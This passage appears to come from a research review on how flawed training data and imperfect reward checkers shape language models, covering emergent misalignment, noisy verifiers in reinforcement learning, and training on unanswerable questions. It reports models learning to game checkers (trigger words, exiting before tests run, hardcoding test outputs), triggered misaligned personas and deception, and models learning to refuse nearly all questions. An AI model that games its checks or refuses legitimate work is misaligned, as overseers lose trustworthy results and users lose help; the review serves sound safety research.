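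Another remedy leaves the bad answers in the data but changes the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to each training prompt an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a data set with 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant gave harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography. These 90, about 3% of the total, shared a formatting instruction.

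Without inoculation, models given the formatting instruction identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without this instruction in the prompt. With it, the rate was close to 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often led models to give the name.

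### How reliable the measurements are

The baseline rate of misalignment in a dose-response curve may not be zero. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of the coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on a taste for toilet humour, compared with 4.0% after training on insecure code in an earlier study. A rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect unusual training data or an oversensitive judge more than the harmful content of the examples. The 20 to 40% rates with cues are too high for that explanation, and Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models trained on secure code, even with similar cues.

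The standard questions also miss some changes altogether. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 data sets, and expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. For a model that was deceptive in half of its answers before fine-tuning, a change of 0.31 would raise the rate to about 66%.

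Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on the standard questions but an average change of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on wrong mathematical answers also gave a score of 0.00, but a change of 0.31 in deception. A developer who looked only at the standard score would place both data sets below the threshold. The standard score correlates well with the average change across behaviours (0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical standard scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

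Susceptibility varied widely between models, with no clear relation to size. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 percentage points worse on general tests. Qwen's score may be near zero because of the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and in Qwen these weights left much of the network untouched. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results would vary between runs.

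Emergent misalignment also appears in tests that use far more than eight questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27%, 35% and 27% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 prompts outside the subjects of their training data. The effect can be large and broad, but its size on one model and test is a poor predictor of its size on another.

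### Looking for a phase transition

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the best-known claim of a phase transition in this kind of training. They reported in 2025 that models trained with a very small set of LoRA weights learn the internal direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes such transitions as established and cites this result across several model families and sizes.

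Rao and colleagues could not consistently reproduce this result. They saved the LoRA weights every five steps and measured how sharply their direction of change turned. In the first round of risky advice, the direction turned suddenly around step 200, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and later rounds had no comparable turn. The weights changed direction repeatedly, whether the model's behaviour was improving or getting worse. Because the study used one model and concentrated on financial advice, its results are stronger evidence against a universal signature than against any sudden change.

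Even a confirmed transition during training would not establish a threshold in the share of bad data. A model might become misaligned suddenly at every share from 5% to 100%, but later in training at lower shares. To look for a phase transition in the share, experimenters would have to apply finite-size scaling to the mixing experiments, using models of several sizes. It would make sense to start with the curves for single questions, where Dubiński and colleagues found abrupt changes.

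## Reinforcement learning with rewards that are sometimes wrong

The fine-tuning experiments used fixed data sets, so the share of bad examples stayed the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, where a checker rewards the model's own answers, the share of wrong rewards can change as the model learns. The model may stop giving answers that the checker wrongly rejects, or give more of those it wrongly accepts. For random errors, theory predicts a threshold where learning fails once the checker does no better than chance, and most audited checkers do much better than that. But a systematic error can destroy a model's accuracy even if it affects few answers at first.

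### Learning from checked answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker is typically a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A common version of the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has four steps for each question:

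1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

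If the checker accepts two of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Why the sign of J matters

Youden's index is J = 1 − FP − FN, where the false positive rate FP is the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and the false negative rate FN is the share of right answers that it fails to reward. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that rewards answers at random, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

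Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how J affects learning. They consider a single question that the model answers wrongly with probability p, and assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The average reward is then

q = (1 − FN)(1 − p) + FP·p = (1 − FN) − Jp

and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right answer earns 1 − FN on average, so its expected advantage is (1 − FN − q)/σ, which simplifies to Jp/σ. A wrong answer earns FP on average, so its expected advantage is (FP − q)/σ, or −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between the two is J/σ.

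The next step is to turn this gap into a change in p. Suppose a single adjustable number z controls p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaged over right and wrong answers, an update changes z in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

The right side is −J times a positive quantity, so the share of wrong answers shrinks if J is above 0, stays the same if J is 0, and grows if J is below 0. If the two error rates are equal, J is 0 when both are one half, which is also the threshold for majority voting.

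For example, a checker with 20% false negatives and 30% false positives has J = 0.5. If 20% of the model's answers are right, this checker rewards 40% of all its answers. The standard deviation of the rewards is then 0.49, so the gap is 0.5 / 0.49 = 1.02. A perfect checker would give a gap of 2.5, so the model learns at about 41% of the speed it would with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J = 0.5. Their equation implies that the delay also depends on σ and grows as the model improves. With the checker in this example, going from 20% to 90% right answers takes about 2.2 times as many steps as with a perfect checker, but going from 90% to 99% takes more than 5 times as many. When a perfect checker finds only a few wrong answers, σ is small, and the division in step 3 magnifies the weight of each one. False negatives keep σ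 large, so the last few wrong answers get less weight.

### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program on a set of tests, then randomly reversed some results to produce the desired error rates. Every run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems at the first attempt. The table shows the share it solved afterwards.

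| Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | J | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy declines gradually as J falls from 1 to 0, then drops to almost zero just below 0. The equation predicts the direction of this change but not its speed. For a model with 12.8% accuracy, it predicts that unlearning at J = −0.1 is about 15 times slower than learning from a perfect checker, which added only 8 percentage points over the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that one reason for the faster drop may be that a worsening model writes answers that exceed the length limit, which score zero even if they were on the way to a right answer. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

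The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. The equation supports this only for models that are usually wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, a checker that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 70% of right ones gives few rewards, and dividing by σ magnifies them. Its J/σ is 1.56, compared with 0.68 for the checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the first checker has the lower value, 0.68 compared with 1.76.

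### Delay and lasting damage

If J stays above 0, the equation predicts that the model will eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues describe this as noise affecting the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". Their runs were too short to show this, because the models trained with wrong rewards had not caught up when training stopped.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of wrong rewards and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the kind of error matters more than its rate. But several of the studies they cite found that random errors also lowered final accuracy, and the best-known evidence of tolerance to wrong rewards is weaker than it looks.

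That evidence comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematical problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. When they did this for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), the model scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. When they did it for 50%, the model failed to learn.

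The model had started at 5%. If it was equally weak on the training problems, about 93% of the answers that earned a reward at the start of the 40% run were wrong. The model may not have needed correct rewards to make most of this progress. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model still reached 70.2%, though its accuracy declined later in training. They conclude that the rewards mostly brought out reasoning patterns the model already had.

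The model may even have been trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant of wrong rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards of 30% of questions, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that tolerance depends on how well a model already suits the task. Both models it tested improved on tasks that suited them, even with random rewards. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will learn.

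### Where the drop occurs

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured a fuller dose-response curve. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and reversed all the test results in each group of answers with a set probability. When they reversed at most 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct results. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. Low rates could still cause small losses, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher.

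A fixed training budget would produce this drop below one half. Reversing a group's rewards also reverses its advantages, so reversing a share f of groups multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2f. The model then needs about 1.7 times as many steps when 20% of groups are reversed, 2.5 times at 30%, 5 times at 40% and 10 times at 45%. A run with steps to spare can still succeed at low error rates, but at some higher rate it becomes too short. As with the perceptron, the error rate at which learning fails depends on the amount of training.

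Errors on individual answers do more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual samples, the models lost 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points. Lv and colleagues had expected these errors to do less harm, arguing that they only make rewards sparser.

One likely reason is how the two kinds of error affect groups where every answer is wrong. If the checker reverses every reward in such a group, all eight answers still have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. If it reverses each reward independently with a probability of 10%, 57% of these groups contain at least one reward that differs from the rest. A single wrong answer with a reward of 1 among seven zeros has an advantage of 2.6, so the update strongly favours it even though it is no more correct than the others. The size of the effect is uncertain because Plesner and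 colleagues ran most of these settings only once or twice and tested the models on 90 problems.

Reward errors that would otherwise only delay learning permanently worsen the result when training includes a KL penalty, which developers often add to keep the model close to the original. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. Suppose the original model gets 80% of answers wrong, and the penalty is set so that training with a perfect checker reduces this to 13%. By the equation for this balance, a checker with 20% false negatives and 30% false positives would leave about 30% of answers wrong, however long training continues. The penalty also makes the sharp transition at J = 0 gradual.

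Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The training lacked the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points, so the training procedure caused part of the drop.

Mistakes in the answer key differ from these other errors because the checker repeats them each time the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi report results from Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct answers in the key with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five mathematical tests fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. The harm grew steadily with the error rate, without an obvious threshold.

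Earlier work found a loss of only about 5% with an answer key that was supposedly all wrong. According to a summary of Zhu and Kang's work published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), the key actually contained many right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the answers in one supposedly wrong set were right. An experimenter who overestimates the error rate in this way will also overestimate the model's tolerance for errors.

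### Errors that a model can exploit

A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the share of new sums that two models got right after training.

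| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
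| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right. Training with any of the random errors raised their accuracy far above that, while rewarding the word "python" made them almost always wrong. Among the random errors, false positives hurt Qwen more and false negatives hurt OLMo more, so neither type is always worse.

When the rewarded word was "python", the models learned to write something like a Python program followed by a made-up output, rather than inserting the word into their usual solutions. When it was "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Their accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer earned a reward, which left no differences in reward within a group to learn from.

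J does not predict the collapse. A checker that rewards every answer containing "python" never rejects a right answer, so J cannot be negative, and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy will never fall. But Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right half the time, and its Python-style answers are right 5% of the time but always earn a reward. Switching to Python style doubles the model's average reward and cuts its accuracy from 50% to 5%.

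A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that rewarded approximate answers on both sides of the right number with one that rewarded them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

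### Why some triggers are worse than others

Egashira and colleagues trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase, to find what decides the outcome. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under a perfect checker. The conditional advantage is negative if those answers are worse than the rest. Four examples show the pattern.

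| Trigger | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The model can earn rewards by getting the sum right or by using the trigger, and the two compete during training. If the trigger is common from the start, the model quickly learns that using it earns rewards. Accuracy then collapses if the trigger belongs to a bad way of answering, or levels off if it belongs to a good one. The trigger "Reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat over and over instead of answering. The trigger "To the result" is part of a normal explanation of an addition, so the model could use it and still get the sum right.

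A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, because the model seldom produces it and meanwhile learns to earn rewards with right answers that don't contain it. A rare trigger with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with the right answers. The first two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but the one that was about twice as common caused a collapse, while the other did almost no harm. This suggests a threshold in the trigger's initial frequency, although two different phrases aren't enough to locate it.

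There is clearer evidence of a threshold in how often the trigger is rewarded. When "python" earned a reward every time, accuracy collapsed. When it did so 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. These results fit a simple comparison of rewards. Qwen can get about 86% of the sums right, so solving them eventually earns more reward than using a trigger that works 80% of the time, and it overtakes a trigger that works 50% of the time much sooner.

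Models can work around false negatives more easily. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic. A model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer on a whole subject, because it then gets no useful signal about that subject.

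Occasionally using a perfect checker helps, but how often it is needed depends on the error. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it in every second step, and even then the models often kept using the trigger while also getting the sums right.

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers, but models also learn to exploit reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which a language model judged the outputs, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another case, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. The ten runs differed only in their random starting conditions, and they split into two groups similar to those Zhao and colleagues reported.

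A small share of bad examples in earlier training can make such a collapse more likely. In one study in the review, researchers first fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which showed the model cheating on its tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only levelled off. Six models are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result fits the idea that a behaviour's initial frequency matters, since the fine-tuning showed the models a way to cheat, which the rewards then reinforced.

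However, models do not exploit every weakness. In another study, incomplete programming tests wrongly accepted some programs. These false positives raised the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points but did not affect accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps.

### How often real checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of several kinds of checker. The last column gives J for each pair of error rates.

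| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

None of the five is near J = 0, so if the errors were random, all of them could train a model, given enough time. The main danger is that some of the errors follow a pattern the model can discover.

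When programs that compare answers with a key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and gave them to four checkers. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst accepted 53.8%. These figures are not a reliable way to compare checkers by name, because two settings of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. In the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

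A model would meet different error rates in training, because models do not produce all the rewritten forms equally often. A model can also learn to leave out a full stop, so this kind of error should mostly delay learning. It still lowers performance in practice. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model scored 51.8% when trained with a rule-based checker and 54.5% when the researchers repaired the checker's false negatives.

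Xin also found a false positive with an exact threshold. One checker accepts any number within 0.01% of the right one, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the right number was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the right number was 10,000 or more. The overall rate of 16% doesn't show this pattern.

Tests of computer programs tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, although only about half of a sample of these were wrong. An automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. But when language models wrote the tests, 61.9% of the tests were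 defective and rejected the correct repair. Whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones therefore depends on who writes it as well as on what it checks.

Language models used as judges tend to accept too many answers, and some accept answers with no content. When given single symbols or stock openings instead of answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In another study in the review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse than when it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. An 81% accurate judge that makes both kinds of error equally often has a J of 0.62, so random errors alone would not explain the decline.

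Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from a language model judge, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests were run. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, its score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct answers they saw, but a larger share of the answers the smaller one accepted were wrong. Each result comes from a single run.

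Almost all of these audits used a fixed set of answers, but during training the checker judges a model that keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. J would be negative for the stronger model if the judge rejected more than 17% of its right answers.

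## Training on questions that have no right answer

A developer can fix a wrong label or reward by replacing it with the right one, but an ill-posed question has no right answer to substitute. If a question asks when a train will arrive but omits the distance, no arrival time is supported, and the only correct target is a different kind of response, such as a request for the distance. Leaving such questions out of training can also do harm, because a model trained only on well-posed questions can stop saying "I don't know". Adding a modest share of unanswerable questions, with the right targets, can restore that behaviour.

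### Kinds of unanswerable question

| Kind | Example | A correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | When does a train arrive that leaves at noon and travels at 60 km/h? | Ask for the distance, or give a formula |
| False premise | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Point out that he won only one |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Shorten the report", with two reports attached | Ask which one |
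| Impossible task | Write a correct program that passes a test requiring 2 + 2 = 5 | Report that the test is wrong |
| Fact the model cannot know | Where is Benedict located? | Say that it does not know |

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define the first kind, a problem with a missing premise, as one that had a single valid answer until someone removed a premise, and now has no valid answer or several.

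Whether a question of the last kind is well-posed depends on what the model knows. The question about Benedict is well-posed for anyone who knows that Benedict is in Hubbard County, Minnesota. A developer has to test the model's knowledge to find such examples, because they cannot be identified by reading the data.

### Correct answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded answer more probable whether or not the question supports it. If the data pair incomplete questions with confident answers, the model learns to answer incomplete questions. Leaving such questions out does not teach the model to decline them either. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a model trained only to answer from supplied documents gave unsupported answers to 24.8% of answerable questions, compared with 8.3% for a model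 trained to recognise when the evidence was insufficient.

Even training on correct answers can do harm if the model has no way of knowing them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on correctly answered questions, using data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

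After 50 passes through the data, enough to fit every example, the model answered 41.8% of the test questions correctly when 36% of the training facts were unknown to it, 38.8% when half were, and 25.8% when all were. The decline is roughly linear. Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at answering questions about facts it already knew. On test facts it had always got right before, it scored 56% after training only on unknown facts and 98% after training on other facts it had always got right.

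The slope depends on how long training lasts, because the model fits unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where the model performed best, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference.

Related work helps explain the mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble those paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews another finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Meta's developers applied the practical lesson by matching Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to the model's existing knowledge.

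If models copy the response they were trained on for unfamiliar facts, changing that response should change their behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of one data set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to 36%.

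### How good questions remove refusals

In reinforcement learning, a refusal usually gets no reward, while a guess is sometimes right. Training on solvable problems therefore discourages refusing, even if every question and every reward is correct. Song, Shi and Zhao measured this effect on unanswerable word problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of them before training on ordinary competition mathematics and 8% afterwards.

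Models trained to reason at length often express doubt that a question can be answered, then answer it anyway. Fan and colleagues removed one necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. In 95.5% of its attempts, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, expressed doubt that the problem was solvable, typically by the second step, but it abstained in only 16.5%. It wrote about 3,200 tokens per problem, compared with 1,200 when the number was present. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, wrote about 200 tokens either way and abstained on 46.9%. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 55.7%.

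Fan and colleagues also showed that a small data set can pass the habit from one model to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote longer answers to school problems and abstained less often on the incomplete ones. They tested only one number of examples, so the result does not show how the effect changes with more or fewer. They also did not train a comparison model on 50 responses to solvable questions, so DeepSeek-R1's general style may account for part of the change.

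### How many unanswerable questions restore refusals

Song and colleagues used the language model o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition or making it contradictory. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with these versions and rewarded "I don't know" as the correct response. The table shows how often three of their models refused, averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions.

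| Model | 0% or 1% unanswerable | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | below 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | about 15% | about 15% | 90% | 95% |

A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, went from 20–25% at the lowest shares to about 75% at a share of 10%. All four curves rise steeply, but Song and colleagues tested no shares between 1% and 10%, so a threshold at 5% would look the same as a steady climb. The rise also occurs at different shares in different models. With a fixed number of training steps, a 1% share gives a model a tenth as many chances to earn a reward for refusing as a 10% share does, so longer training might move the rise to a lower share. Some of the rewritten problems were ambiguous, some were unrealistic and some lacked premises, and the researchers did not vary these kinds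 separately.

Making 10% of the training questions unanswerable reduced accuracy on solvable mathematics problems by mostly 0 to 5 percentage points, though by 10 on one small test. The evidence that models also learned to recognise unanswerable questions in other subjects is less convincing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but the tests included no answerable ones, so it may have been refusing most questions outside mathematics.

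Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, measured refusals on ordinary questions. They used group-relative updates to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer by searching Wikipedia. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches.

| Unanswerable questions in training | Refusals, original model | Accuracy, original model | Refusals, fine-tuned first | Accuracy, fine-tuned first |
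|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

For the original model, refusals begin to climb quickly somewhere between 10% and 20%. For the fine-tuned one, the curve is almost flat.

Comparing rewards suggests one reason. Suppose a model cannot tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and a right answer and a justified refusal each earn 1. If u is the share of unanswerable questions and a is the model's accuracy on the rest, always refusing earns u on average and always answering earns (1 − u)a. Refusing everything earns more once u exceeds a/(1 + a). This threshold is 20% for a model with 25% accuracy. For one with 54% accuracy it is 35%, which is above the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. A weak model can therefore learn to refuse everything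 at a share of unanswerable questions that would not have this effect on a stronger one. The comparison is also consistent with Song and colleagues' result at 10%. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen models solved about half of the answerable problems, so refusing everything would not have increased their reward.

The size of the reward for refusing can matter less than expected. When Zhang and colleagues gave every refusal a reward of 0.05, the original model refused 99.9% of questions. Group-relative updates rescale the rewards within each group, so a single refusal among 15 wrong answers has an advantage of 3.9 whether it earns 0.05 or 1. A model that is usually wrong at the start of training will produce many such groups.

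Results from supervised fine-tuning are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals levelled off at 11 to 13% when between 10% and 30% of the demonstrations were refusals. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a banking assistant, tested the most closely spaced shares of any of these studies, from 10% to 30% unanswerable questions in steps of two points. The best balance was at 22%, and beyond 26% the model's ability to answer answerable questions declined sharply. The paper does not give the scores at each step, so the range of shares over which the drop occurred is unclear.

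Two other experiments from 2026 showed a trade-off, but no sudden jump was reported. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Persona*, trained a small model to identify people from pictures, voices and text, including some cases where the person was missing from the records. As the share of such cases rose from zero to a half, correct abstentions rose from 0.6% to 63.0%, while correct answers about people who were present fell from 43.0% to 24.3%. The share alone does not determine the result, because changing only the rewards at a fixed share of 37.5% produced correct abstention rates from 8.4% to 28.8%. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, compared training with 10%, 30% and 50% missing-premise problems, which is too few points to rule out a threshold. Handling of incomplete problems was best at 50%, but ordinary reasoning suffered, so they chose 30% as a compromise.

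### Tasks that cannot be done

An impossible task is usually harmless in group-based reinforcement learning, because when every attempt in a group fails, the model doesn't change and only computation is wasted. Before training, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the model always failed, to avoid this waste.

This protection disappears if the checker can be fooled. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment built to study this, with 103 programming problems whose tests require wrong outputs. Honest programs fail, so only programs that cheat are rewarded. A program can cheat by exiting before the tests run, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

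Cheating is the only way to get reward on an impossible task, whereas on a solvable one, honest solutions are also rewarded and may eventually get more reward than the cheat, as they did in some of Egashira and colleagues' experiments. If a model cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a cheat, which training then strongly reinforces. If it does so in 10% of attempts, more than half of the groups contain one. Models may also cheat more often on impossible tasks even before training reinforces it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested exploited planted loopholes more often as puzzles such as Wordle became harder.

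This feedback could make failures increase abruptly as the share of impossible tasks grows, but no published experiment seems to have varied that share with a checker that can be fooled. All the problems in *Shallow Beliefs* had wrong tests, so it covers only the 100% case.

### Keeping the question and changing the target

The evidence favours keeping at least some ill-posed examples and giving them a correct target. If all of them are deleted, they can't teach the model to answer unanswerable questions, but nothing is left to offset the pressure to answer that comes from solvable ones. Training on unanswerable questions need not make a model worse at solvable ones. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 60% unanswerable questions, with a reward that discouraged further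 reasoning once the model had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer.

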